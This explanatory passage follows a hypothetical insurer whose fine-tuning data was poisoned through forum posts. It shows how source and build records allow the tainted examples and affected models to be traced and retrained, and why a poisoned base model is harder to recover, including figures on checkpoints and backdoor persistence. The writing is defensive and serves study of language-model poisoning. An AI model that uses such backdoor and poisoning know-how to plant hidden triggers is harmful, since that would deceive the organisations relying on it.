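With source records, the insurer can find the 4,000 examples and narrow them to the 310 that date from those weeks. The parent field also lets it find another 120 examples that a model wrote from the same posts. Its build records show that claims-v3 and a fraud detector used this data but claims-v2 did not, so the insurer can go back to claims-v2 the same day. Deleting the 430 examples doesn't change weights that a model has already learned, so the insurer fine-tunes both affected models again from their base model.

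Without records, the insurer has only a dataset whose hash still matches. It can search the dataset for the wording of the posts the forum has identified, but this will miss the rewritten versions. It may not know which models used the data, or whether claims-v2 is safer than claims-v3. It can either discard everything that looks like forum text and retrain every model, or keep using models that may contain a backdoor.

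The problem is much harder if the base model's developer also trained on the forum. The insurer cannot remove anything from that model, and the developer may have to repeat months of training. Saved checkpoints help only if the poison arrived late. When 250 documents are scattered at random, the first one appears on average after 1/251 of the training, or 0.4%, so restarting from a checkpoint saved just before that point avoids almost no retraining. If the developer added the forum only for the last fifth of training, and recorded this, it can keep the first 80%. Further training on clean text would take less computation than restarting from either point, but it weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor only slowly.
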